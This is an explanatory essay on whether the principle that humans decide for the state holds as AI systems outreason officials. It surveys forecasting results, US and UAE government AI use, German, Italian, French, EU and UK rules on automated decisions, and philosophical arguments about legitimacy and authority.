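# Human control of state decisions when AI systems reason better than officials

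## The principle that people decide for the state, and what now tests it

Human control of state decisions is the principle that a person is responsible for every decision a public authority makes about someone. It has three parts: a person makes the decision; that person owes an explanation to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, which is what accountability usually means; and the chain of people who answer to one another ends with the voters. Older constitutions rarely spell out the first part, presumably because there was no alternative to a human decision-maker. AI systems are now a possible alternative. They match or beat trained people on some kinds of analysis, and governments have begun to use them for permits, refunds, licence renewals and advice to ministers. An official who signs a decision that an AI system prepared still formally satisfies the principle, even if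 the official cannot assess the grounds for the decision. Lawyers and political theorists disagree about whether that is enough.

Their disagreement depends on a few terms. An official is anyone who holds public office and exercises state power under law, from a caseworker to a minister. An administrative decision is a binding act by which a public authority settles a matter for a person or a group, such as a tax assessment or the refusal of a benefit. Sometimes the statute and the facts leave only one lawful answer, such as whether a claimant is over the age limit. In other cases the official has discretion, meaning they can choose between several lawful outcomes, as when a tax office can decide whether to let a debtor pay in instalments.

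States use machines in decisions in two ways. With full automation, no person is involved in the individual case. Traffic lights are an early and very simple example, and the legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026) notes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that they replaced policemen long ago. With decision support, a system recommends, scores or drafts, and a person formally decides. That person may be a caseworker who rebuilds each file from scratch or one who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day.

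### From the voter to the caseworker

Suppose a benefits office turns down a woman's claim for housing support. A caseworker signed the letter. The ministry appointed him, and he works under the minister's instructions. The head of government chose the minister, parliament put the head of government in office, and voters elected parliament. This unbroken line of election, appointment and instruction is called the chain of legitimation. It connects the caseworker's power to the people, and it gives the claimant ways to challenge the refusal. She can ask the office to reconsider, or she can sue, and a court can overturn the decision. If the fault lies in the instructions, a member of parliament can question the minister, and if enough people are angry, the government may lose the next election.

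According to Engel, German constitutional law strictly requires an act of the state to have both personal and substantive legitimacy. Personal legitimacy means that the official came into office through a decision that traces back, through the government, to parliament. Substantive legitimacy means that any interference with freedom or property rests on a statute. As an exception, private bodies sometimes exercise delegated public powers, but the state has to justify this explicitly. Superior expertise can serve as the justification. It is also the main thing an AI system would have to offer, although the private bodies consist of people.

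In the United States, federal agencies answer to the people through an elected president, who recently gained more direct control over some of them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the ruling as giving up some of the agencies' competence in an attempt to make clear to the public who is responsible.

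The chain rests on an idea about why anyone should obey the state. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, distinguish input legitimacy, the right to rule that comes from the people's say in decisions, from output legitimacy, the right to rule that comes from good results. A very capable machine might improve the results while reducing the people's say.

Engel reports a laboratory experiment that offers some evidence on how much people would mind having less say in state decisions. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for some influence over which ones received it. The more influence the rules gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most also expected, correctly, that other participants would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable.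 Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted a say mainly to get the result they liked. If that holds more widely, many citizens might trade some of their say for better results. However, students choosing between charities are in a very different position from a family that has just lost its housing support, and the experiment did not involve a machine that decides.

### The amateur and the expert

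Politicians knew less than their own staff long before AI. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Bureaucracy* that the political master always stands before the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a people voting in referendums, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. Frederick the Great issued furious decrees to abolish serfdom, and the Prussian administration ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways the weakest master, because he hears about the country only from the officials he is supposed to control, whereas a constitutional king can also learn from public criticism. Officials also protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret, and they prefer a badly informed parliament.

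Judges face the same problem. Caputo recalls that during the deliberations over *Chevron*, which involved emissions modelling, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo calls the general pattern the capability-accountability trap. A government needs experts to deal with complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public then find the experts' work hard to follow.

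States have long relied on officials who know more than the rulers they serve. On Weber's account, rulers kept control largely through their hold over the official as a person. The professional official depends on his post for his living and standing, and training and habit make him obey. Others are waiting for promotion, so the ruler can replace him if he is inconvenient. Rulers also set experts against each other in councils, where each had to defend his advice before colleagues who knew the field. Modern states add an oath of office, disciplinary proceedings and criminal penalties for taking bribes, and they rely to some extent on officials' consciences. Apart from the councils, none of these controls requires the ruler to understand the official's work, so a minister can dismiss an engineer whose calculations he cannot follow.

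The expert may now be an AI system rather than a person. It has no pension to lose and no rival for its job, and the state cannot swear it in or imprison it. No court can hold it to the values its developers trained into it, as it can hold an official to an oath. The state can switch the system off, replace it, or sue the company that supplied it, but these measures correct faults only after someone has noticed them, while the threat of dismissal influences officials even when nobody is watching.

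Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine to describe its strength. He thought it developed more perfectly the more it kept love, hatred and everything else incalculable out of official business. But he was describing an organisation made up of people with careers, and an AI system differs from it in that respect, even though it might appear to complete the development he described.

Setting one expert against another seems the old method most likely to survive, since a ministry can put the same question to systems from several suppliers. But it may work less well than it did with people. Engel points out that different language models have probably learned from similar data, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than agreement between advisers who trained and worked separately.

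### What it means to outreason an official

Reasoning better than an official means being better at technical analysis, forecasting, and handling records too large for one person to read. It does not include better judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. A system may predict more accurately than any ministry how many deaths a stricter air standard would prevent and how much it would add to electricity bills, but a better forecast does not settle how large an increase in bills is justified to prevent those deaths.

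Forecasting allows the cleanest comparison of human and AI judgment, because events show who was right. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result on a separate test against people with outstanding forecasting records. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some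 of the best human forecasters*.

Four of the ten professionals in Wilson's comparison still outscored every individual bot. A pooled team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points, so a government that buys an ordinary system should not expect the performance of the best. But the people in these contests are among the best forecasters in the world. Most ministries do not employ anyone like them, and the average official would probably do worse against the bots.

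AI's larger advantage may be its speed and breadth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a professional forecaster writes that a language model can do a week's research in half an hour. One agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He has worked with the company that built this agent, so his account calls for some caution, but he also concedes that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. He argues that judgement matters less than he used to think, because forecasters often rely on it only when proper analysis would take too long.

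Work in public administration often involves more text than any official could read. Caputo recounts that when American regulators revised the national standard for fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. An AI system that can read all of that has an advantage even if it reasons no better than an official about any given page.

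An experiment also shows that the choice of ends is a separate matter. Engel and his colleagues gave four leading language models three versions of the trolley dilemma, in which one can save five people at the cost of one. In the first, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, and all four models chose to intervene more often than human participants did. In the second, the bystander has to push a man off a bridge, and in the third, saving five patients means sacrificing a sixth who would otherwise survive. In these two versions, Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant, while the other three models readily sacrificed one person for the five. Engel traces such differences to the training and safeguards that each company adds, much of it proprietary. All four models were state of the art, so high capability had evidently not led them to the same view of what matters, though trolley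 problems are artificial and human officials disagree about them too. A ministry that picks a supplier may therefore also be picking a moral outlook, probably without knowing what it is.

### How far governments have gone

The best count of government AI comes from the United States. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Caputo reports that 445 uses, or about one in eight, are "high-impact", meaning they must meet minimum risk-management standards before an agency may operate them.

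The total overstates the government's use of AI in some ways and understates it in others. It covers every stage of development, and only 1,818 of the uses had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Typical entries involve summarising text, finding patterns in data, predictive modelling or running a chatbot, which mostly sounds like decision support or ordinary office work. But the total also leaves some uses out. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office that collects the figures, lets agencies certify some uses of common commercial products without listing each one, and exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies even from that. Agencies must always list high-impact uses individually, but they differ a good deal in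 how many they disclose, according to the news site FedScoop, so the 445 is less reliable than it looks. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably reflects both better reporting and real expansion, plus an unusual jump at NASA.

The United Arab Emirates has set a much larger goal. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The Dubai Media Office's official announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers' assessments during the two years will depend on how well and how fast they adopt it.

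People remain formally in charge. In May the cabinet put each minister or head of entity in charge of the team responsible for the change there, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Huda Al Hashimi described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" when more than 100 federal officials met in August, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

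Since then, progress has come at the lowest and highest levels of government. The state news agency WAM reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that Abu Dhabi's service platform now renews certain licences before the holder asks, and that Ajman has renewed a trade licence through an AI agent. Dubai's electricity and water utility announced on December 3 that all 21 of its services run on AI agents. One agent checks the documents in refund applications and matches proof of payment against the records, according to WAM's *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026). Most of this work seems to involve little discretion, so automating it poses the least challenge to the principle that people decide for the state.

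At the top of government, the Abu Dhabi Executive Council began in September to use an AI platform that analyses proposals before its meetings. Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that the federal cabinet acquired an AI adviser the same month. Both systems only support decisions, but they do so where discretion is widest, and they advise the people Weber described as amateurs.

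The cabinet approved a full strategy on November 25. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the target as "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures. This sounds milder than April's target of autonomous decision-making, but it is unclear whether the policy changed or only the wording. The same meeting approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents, and set March 2027 for opening an AI assistant called Mira to everyone who uses federal services. Two days later, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported that 17 partners had signed up.

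Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital affairs, called the April plan reckless. They argue that once agents run a service, nobody can say clearly who is in charge or who made a decision, and that human oversight disappears through a series of purchasing choices that nobody debates. Their evidence comes from older systems in other countries, so it supports a warning about the Emirati programme more than a conclusion that the programme is reckless.

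The Emirates are also an incomplete test of the principle. They are a federation of hereditary monarchies where voters do not choose the cabinet, so the plan tests the first two parts of the principle but not the third. An elected government that copied it would have to show that its decisions were still accountable to voters. WAM lists human oversight "where required" among the programme's essential elements. Legislators in Germany and the European Union have begun to specify where human oversight is required.

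## Where the law requires a human decision

Few countries have a general law on when the state may let a machine decide. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares eleven legal systems, including the European Union, the United States and China. All of them provide for some human supervision of automated decisions, but the requirement is much stronger in some than in others. German law rules out full automation wherever an official has discretion. British law allows a public body to use an algorithm unless some other rule forbids it.

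Whether the case for requiring a human decision weakens as AI improves depends less on how strict the rule is than on the reason for it. Some rules require a person because machines do part of the job badly. A machine may miss an unusual fact, fail to explain a refusal or misapply a vague standard such as the public interest. The case for these rules, which rest on competence, weakens as machines improve. Better machines do not affect rules that rest on authority, which require a person because only certain people may exercise public power, however good anyone else would be at it. A retired judge, for example, can no longer convict anyone, even if she knows the law better than her successor.

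A law may require a human decision because AI systems can make mistakes or fail to explain their reasoning, or for some other reason. One way to tell is to ask whether the rule would still serve a purpose if a system made fewer mistakes than any official and explained every step. Legislators rarely say which reason they had in mind, and several of the most important rules rest on both.

### Germany and the limits of software

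Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it for that type of decision. The decision must also involve neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, which is the room an authority has to judge whether the facts meet a vague legal standard. Examiners have such a margin when they decide whether an essay deserves a pass. The rule was largely a by-product of tax reform. The federal government set out in 2016 to digitalise tax assessment, and parliament then added similar rules to the codes for social benefits and general administration to keep the three codes consistent (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026, *Germany*). Authorities have hardly used section 35a since. The few examples include notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration.

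On one common reading, parliament wanted to confine full automation to simple cases that software could handle and courts could fully review. That reading bases the rule on competence, and German scholars have largely debated its limits on the same basis. Some would extend the ban to decisions that depend on a phrase like "prevailing public interest". The law allows only one right answer in such decisions, but these scholars thought an algorithm could not find it. Others would relax the ban where the facts leave an official only one lawful choice, or where internal guidelines have already settled how to use that discretion.

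When these arguments took shape, German offices mostly used deterministic software, in which programmers had written every step and the same input always gave the same output. A language model can now write a reasoned assessment of the public interest in a planning dispute. The assessment may be wrong, but it is no longer plausible that machines cannot apply terms like "public interest" at all.

The tax and social benefits codes are worded more flexibly. They allow full automation as long as nothing in the individual case calls for an official, and which cases do can change as technology improves. A tax return goes to a person if the tax office's risk software flags it, if a random check selects it, or if the taxpayer requests this in a special field on the form. Elsewhere in Europe, Ferrari Zumbini reports that the Spanish region of Aragon forbids automated decisions that require subjective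 criteria. Estonia's rule is the most openly based on the algorithm's competence. An official there must step in when the algorithm cannot safeguard values such as privacy, security or a fair result, which, read literally, means the duty ends once the algorithm can safeguard them.

Section 35a is also partly about authority. Parliament wanted to choose which decisions were suitable for automation instead of leaving that choice to the administration. This protects the legislature's power but does not require an official to decide any individual case.

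Some German lawyers wondered whether an automated notice could be an administrative decision, since no official had formed the intention to issue it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, following the legal scholar Jan Ziekow, answer that German law already recognises decisions that nobody intended. In some fields, a permit counts as granted if the office fails to respond in time. The federal government now wants to make such deemed approvals the norm, and it planned to put a bill before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). But these approvals benefit the applicant, and the comparison may not extend to a refusal or a tax demand, which is a harsher use of public power.

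The ban is also weaker than it looks. A law for a particular field can depart from section 35a, which serves mainly as a warning to the legislature. Scholars tend to consider a decision automated without the necessary legal provision unlawful but effective until someone challenges it. A court may overlook the error if it did not affect the outcome. Letting a machine exercise discretion is a more serious fault and can make the decision void.

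### The German states

Seven states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria left out both of the section's conditions when it passed its Digital Act in 2022. Bavarian authorities must instead regularly check their decision-making algorithms for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and make it easy for people to get advice and a hearing in person. This is close to a pure competence rule, because it relies on quality control instead of a ban.

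The *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung (HKIVerwG)*, a bill that the opposition Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) introduced in Hesse in May 2025, would let authorities automate any decision that involves no discretion. It would keep the ban on automating discretionary decisions, except where settled practice already binds the authority to one answer in similar cases. Any further automation would require a new act of parliament. Anyone who received an automated decision, or one that a high-risk or profiling system had prepared, could object within a month, free of charge. The decision would then count as never delivered, and only a human could issue a new one.

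The bill relies on both reasons. Its exception for settled practice rests on the assumption that software can follow a pattern but cannot judge a new kind of case. The right to object that it gives people does not depend on any error, so they would keep it even if the software were always right.

The bill has little prospect of becoming law. The CDU, SPD, AfD and Free Democrats all voted against it in the digital committee in April 2026, and on May 12, with the Free Democrats absent, the committee recommended that the full parliament reject it at third reading (Hessischer Landtag, 2026). Schleswig-Holstein already has a similar right to object. Its authorities must also classify each AI system as assistance, delegation or autonomous decision, and be able to attribute every decision to an employee, according to *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung*, a NEGZ presentation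 by the lawyer David Wagner.

Article 12 of the Bremen constitution of 1947 contains the plainest statement of human authority in German law: "Man outranks technology and machines," in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's translation. This ranking does not depend on what machines can do, so no improvement in AI could undermine it. But the sentence does not specify which decisions a person has to make. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect it mainly with the principle that people should be free to choose whether to deal with the state electronically.

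### Naming a responsible person

Italian law comes closer to a working rule of authority. The rule developed from disputes over an algorithm that assigned teachers to state schools after a 2015 reform. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) recount in *Italy* that an administrative court in Lazio rejected the method outright because it held that no algorithm could provide the safeguards of a fair procedure. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed. In April 2019 it welcomed automation for standardised procedures that involve no discretion. That December, in judgment 8472/2019, it set three conditions: people must be able to understand how the algorithm works, the algorithm must not discriminate, and it must not be the sole basis of the decision. An official has to check the result and either confirm or reject it.

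The judges took the rule against sole reliance partly from EU data protection law. They also observed, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) quotes, that these tools involve choices and assumptions that are "far from neutral". If choosing a system's data and criteria builds values into it, whoever makes those choices exercises some public power before any case arrives, and that may be a private supplier. Greater accuracy would not remove this objection, because the objection concerns who made the choices.

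Law 132 of September 2025 turned the judges' rule into a statute. Under Article 14, AI in public administration may only support the work of a person, who "remains solely responsible" for the resulting measures. The statute also leaves treatment decisions to doctors and reserves for judges the interpretation of the law, the assessment of evidence and the ruling. None of these provisions makes an exception for systems that outperform the person, so they rest mainly on the person's authority to decide.

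However, they do not settle how much the responsible person has to do. An official who accepts every recommendation after a glance would still formally be solely responsible. Italian legislators have also been inconsistent. The Public Contracts Code of 2023 directs authorities to use automated procedures to evaluate tenders wherever possible, and it does not limit AI to decisions that involve no discretion.

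Austria's general procedure law requires that an authorised person approve each written decision and that the document name that person. The Constitutional Court accepted that authorities may automate decisions if a specific statute attributes each one to the competent authority and waives the signature. The tax code does this through a legal fiction, treating an automated assessment as approved by the tax office although nobody there has looked at it. Finland built its legislation around the liability of individual officials.

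The Austrian government now wants a general legal basis for full automation. The explanatory notes to a 2026 draft, published by Parlament Österreich, describe the current requirement of human approval as an obstacle. A summary of the draft, also from Parlament Österreich, justifies the change on the ground that automated systems can contribute to efficient procedures. By the end of May the draft had become a government bill, Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026). Under such a law the decision would still belong to the authority. A rule of authority may therefore remain unaffected by technical progress, yet be easy to satisfy if it requires only that a decision be attributed to an office.

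### Control of the rules

France requires people to control the rules an algorithm applies, even where nobody decides the individual case. In 2018 parliament widened the range of decisions the administration could base solely on an algorithm. A group of senators objected that officials would give up their power to judge individual situations, and that self-learning systems would apply rules nobody knew in advance. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the change on the understanding that the administration defines the rules and criteria beforehand.

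The Council relied on several safeguards. The decision letter must state that an algorithm was used, and the person concerned can ask for its main features. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. People must be able to appeal to the administration, which must then reconsider without relying on the algorithm alone. The authority may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, in decisions based solely on an algorithm.

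The authority must also understand the system and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

That conclusion combines both reasons. The duty to explain is partly a matter of competence, since better methods for understanding AI systems could make it easier to fulfil. The ban on self-revision protects authority, because a machine that adopts new rules unchecked takes over a power that belongs to the government and parliament, however good the rules are. A language model usually stays fixed after training, so it does not revise itself between cases. But nobody wrote its rules down beforehand, so an authority would struggle to show that it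 had defined the criteria in advance.

Sweden has Europe's most permissive statute on automated state decisions. Under section 28 of its Administration Act of 2017, a decision can be made by one official, by several officials together, or by an automated process. This includes discretionary decisions, and an authority needs no further statute to automate them. The authority's ordinary duties, such as acting objectively and giving reasons, still apply. Swedish law therefore leaves public power with the authority but does not require a person to exercise it in each case.

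### What European Union law adds

All these national rules except the British ones must comply with European Union law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws that contain suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public authorities because it lets a national parliament permit full automation.

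The article rests on both reasons. The regulation's preamble mentions the risk of errors and discrimination, which are failures of competence. But in its 1992 explanation of an earlier version of the rule, the European Commission worried that a computer's result looks so objective that the human decision-maker might give up their responsibility. Decision-makers would be more likely to do this with a more accurate machine.

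On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that the ban can cover decision support, which the word "solely" had for years seemed to exclude. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how the company had arrived at her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, because otherwise companies could avoid the ban by splitting the calculation from the final step. A later judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, dealt with the explanation people can demand.

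The same reasoning would apply to a caseworker who signs whatever a system recommends. NEGZ's presentation argues that the closer AI comes to issuing a decision, the more likely its output is to determine the result. The test is hard to apply, though. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who fears that the Court has weakened legal protection, because it is easy to establish whether a person took part but much harder to prove how far they relied on a score.

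An Austrian case suggests what might satisfy the test. The public employment service, AMS, developed a system that scores jobseekers' prospects, and the Federal Administrative Court classed it as an assistance system rather than a solely automated decision. According to the presentation, counsellors had to meet each jobseeker, discuss the score and record any disagreement. They received training against bias and had to treat the score as a second opinion, while the service monitored whether they were adopting scores routinely. These precautions are sensible, but counsellors may still depart from the score too rarely to matter.

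Under the SCHUFA test, more decisions would come under Article 22 as AI systems became more reliable, because officials would have better reasons to follow them and would draw strongly on their output more often. National parliaments could respond by passing laws that permit such decisions, so the test may lead to more legislation rather than more human judgement.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals and their personal data. Della Cananea imagines a city that has a language model redesign its bus routes and adopts the plan unchanged. A woman who had asked the city to keep her stop now finds it 900 metres from her home. The GDPR does not help her, because the plan does not involve her personal data. In Germany she would also struggle to bring a case, because the planning rules protect the community and not her in particular. Many of the decisions on which AI might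 be most useful, such as transport plans or pollution limits, also apply to the public in general.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, resist automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override the output and stop the system. A public body that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

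Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a surveillance camera to a database, where two qualified people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 was due to apply to most of the systems it covers from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

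The stated purpose of human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article's case for oversight therefore depends mostly on whether the person overseeing the system reduces those risks. If a system made fewer harmful mistakes alone than with a person who kept overruling it, that purpose would count against letting the person intervene.

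### Outside the European Union

The United States has no general statute on automated decisions by public authorities, so older rules apply whether or not an agency uses a machine. Constitutional due process requires notice and reasons, and courts can set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The more specific requirements come from White House memoranda, which a new president can replace. According to Ferrari Zumbini, the Biden administration's 2024 framework stressed human review and appeal, and the Trump administration replaced it in 2025 with one that prioritizes rapid adoption. The newer memorandum still requires human oversight of high-impact uses.

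People in China have a formal right to reject decisions made without human involvement, but no citizen there has sued the government over an automated administrative decision. Human control can also cause harm. In June 2022, officials in Henan province manipulated the Covid health-code system to give red codes to hundreds of people who planned to protest over a bank fraud. The codes barred them from travelling. A rule that requires a human decision offers little protection unless someone independent can hold the decision-maker to account.

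Britain kept Article 22 in its own law after leaving the EU and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows public bodies and companies to fully automate significant decisions. They must inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data. For other decisions, a person therefore gets involved mainly when someone complains, which makes most sense if the automated decisions are usually right.

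British judges also apply an older principle that if parliament has given a public body discretion to use case by case, the body may not bind itself in advance to a fixed way of using it. Della Cananea mentions this no-fettering rule when discussing the bus routes. The rule developed in response to officials who followed rigid policies, but an authority that routinely adopts a model's output might face the same objection. It could not defend itself by proving that the model was accurate, because parliament gave the choice to the authority.

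## The view that only a person can decide in the people's name

British judges who apply the no-fettering rule separate the question of who may make a choice from the question of who would make it well. Some philosophers and lawyers think the same distinction holds for all public power. On their view, an AI system could reason better than every official and still have no right to decide anything. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), researchers on fair algorithms often propose statistical tests for using power fairly without asking whether anyone should have conferred that power.

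The view is hardest to defend when an AI system makes better decisions than an official. For example, a man with multiple sclerosis may be legally entitled to a disability benefit even though his symptoms come and go. An AI system that reads his medical records might correctly grant his claim, while an official who meets him on a good day and sees him walk without trouble might wrongly refuse it. Most people in his position would choose the AI system. Anyone who believes that only a person may decide has to explain what the man loses when the system grants his claim, and whether that loss matters more than the benefit the official would have denied him.

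### Decisions in the name of citizens

The Israeli legal philosophers Dorfman and Harel deny that an AI system can make a public decision at all. In their chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), they start from the idea that the value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good they are. Public decisions are of this kind because officials make them in everyone's name. In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), the book that contains the chapter, they add that such decisions must be consistent with citizens' perspectives. If they are, the decisions belong to the citizens, who can then bear responsibility for them.

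On this view, a decision is the public's own only if people can see how it was made, take part in the process and challenge the result. Dorfman and Harel argue that algorithms often meet these conditions poorly or not at all. They consider the failure structural, so they do not expect better technology to fix it. They conclude that AI decisions cannot count as public decisions, and that a state's widespread reliance on them distances the public from the state's decisions and undermines the public's authorship of them.

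The argument depends mainly on the claim that algorithms are inherently unable to meet the conditions for legitimacy. If they merely tend to be opaque and hard to challenge, governments should build better ones. A system that published its criteria, took evidence from claimants and corrected mistakes they pointed out would seem to meet all the conditions at least as well as a busy benefits office does. The best support for the claim is probably the argument's starting point, that legitimacy depends on who decides. Citizens can regard an official as one of themselves, acting on their behalf, and it is harder to think of a machine that way. But the conditions about openness and challenge offer little to persuade someone who doubts that this matters.

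Open Legal Blog Archive's *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) presents a related theory, also about the extent to which machine learning compromises the public character of a decision. Treating publicness as a matter of degree seems easier to defend than flatly denying that a machine's decision can be public. It also lets a government argue that a small loss of publicness is worth a large gain in accuracy.

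Officials already apply many rules mechanically. A clerk who compares a date of birth with an age limit uses no judgement, and if a machine replaces her, the decision still comes from the parliament that set the limit. Dorfman and Harel's argument looks weak here, and German law also allows legislators to automate such decisions. The disability claim is harder. The law may allow only one right answer, but finding it takes judgement when a man can climb stairs on Monday and cannot leave his bed on Thursday. Even so, parliament decided that people as ill as he is should receive the money. The machine carries out that decision, while the official, although she acts in the citizens' name, wrongly refuses his claim. The man loses nothing by having a machine decide, and any loss to the public seems small compared with her error.

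Citizens could also authorise a machine by statute, which would appear to make its decisions theirs. Dorfman and Harel apply their theory to privatisation too, and an Israeli case suggests how they might reply. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a statute that allowed a private company to run a prison. The court held that the transfer of power in itself violated the prisoners' liberty and dignity, whether or not the company would treat them worse than the state did. So a parliament may follow every procedure and still be unable to hand over certain powers. But the court's reasoning relied partly on the company's pursuit of profit, which would not apply to a system the state owns and runs, so the comparison is strongest where a private supplier controls how the system works.

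### Being right and being in charge

The American political philosopher David Estlund offers an objection that applies to human experts as well as machines. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he examines the old argument that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know the better ones, and that these people should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to grant that such experts exist, but he denies that knowing the better answers gives them any right to rule.

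Tasioulas draws a parallel with private life in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. People have reason to choose their own life partner, even if they reasonably believe that a benevolent parent or a government data analyst has better judgement.

Estlund also argues that the state's power must be justified in a way that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, because people cannot simply opt out of it. Rule by experts fails this requirement because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. AI systems may weaken the claim about disagreement, since forecasting contests now produce scores that anyone can check, so a system's superiority at forecasting is hardly a matter of opinion. But no later event will settle whether the man with multiple sclerosis was too ill to work. A test of the machine would have to compare its answers with those of doctors or judges, and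 reasonable people could disagree about which ones to use.

Estlund's objection leaves open whether a legislature could give a machine the right to decide the man's claim. He refutes anyone who infers that right from a good test score, but a machine that handled benefits would get its power from parliament, just as the official gets hers from the ministry that appointed her. Neither would be in charge merely because of superior reasoning. Estlund also treats the quality of decisions as relevant, since his own defence of democracy rests partly on its tendency to do better than chance. Authority includes the power to make binding decisions even when they are wrong, so the man has to appeal against the official's refusal and cannot simply collect the money. But this gives him no reason to prefer her decision to a machine's.

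### Good government without self-government

A democrat could still object after parliament has authorised the machine. Some theorists hold the non-instrumental view that self-government is valuable for its own sake. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) apply this view to a case in which a company supplies a government with software for high-stakes decisions. The officials do not understand the software's logic. The chief executive is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in the government, and she has built in sounder principles than the officials asked for. The community ends up better off. Loi and Spielkamp compare this with an unelected government that serves its people better than an elected one would. They call the arrangement a benign form of technocracy (rule by technical experts) and say that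 it is no longer democratic self-government.

They make the same point with the example of a man who uses a dating app. His idea of the perfect partner is so misguided that he has never found one. He takes part in an experiment without understanding what he has agreed to. The app gives him the match its own algorithm rates worst, and he finds a partner for the first time. The app serves his interests, but he has no meaningful control over it, because he would have rejected the match if he had known how it was chosen.

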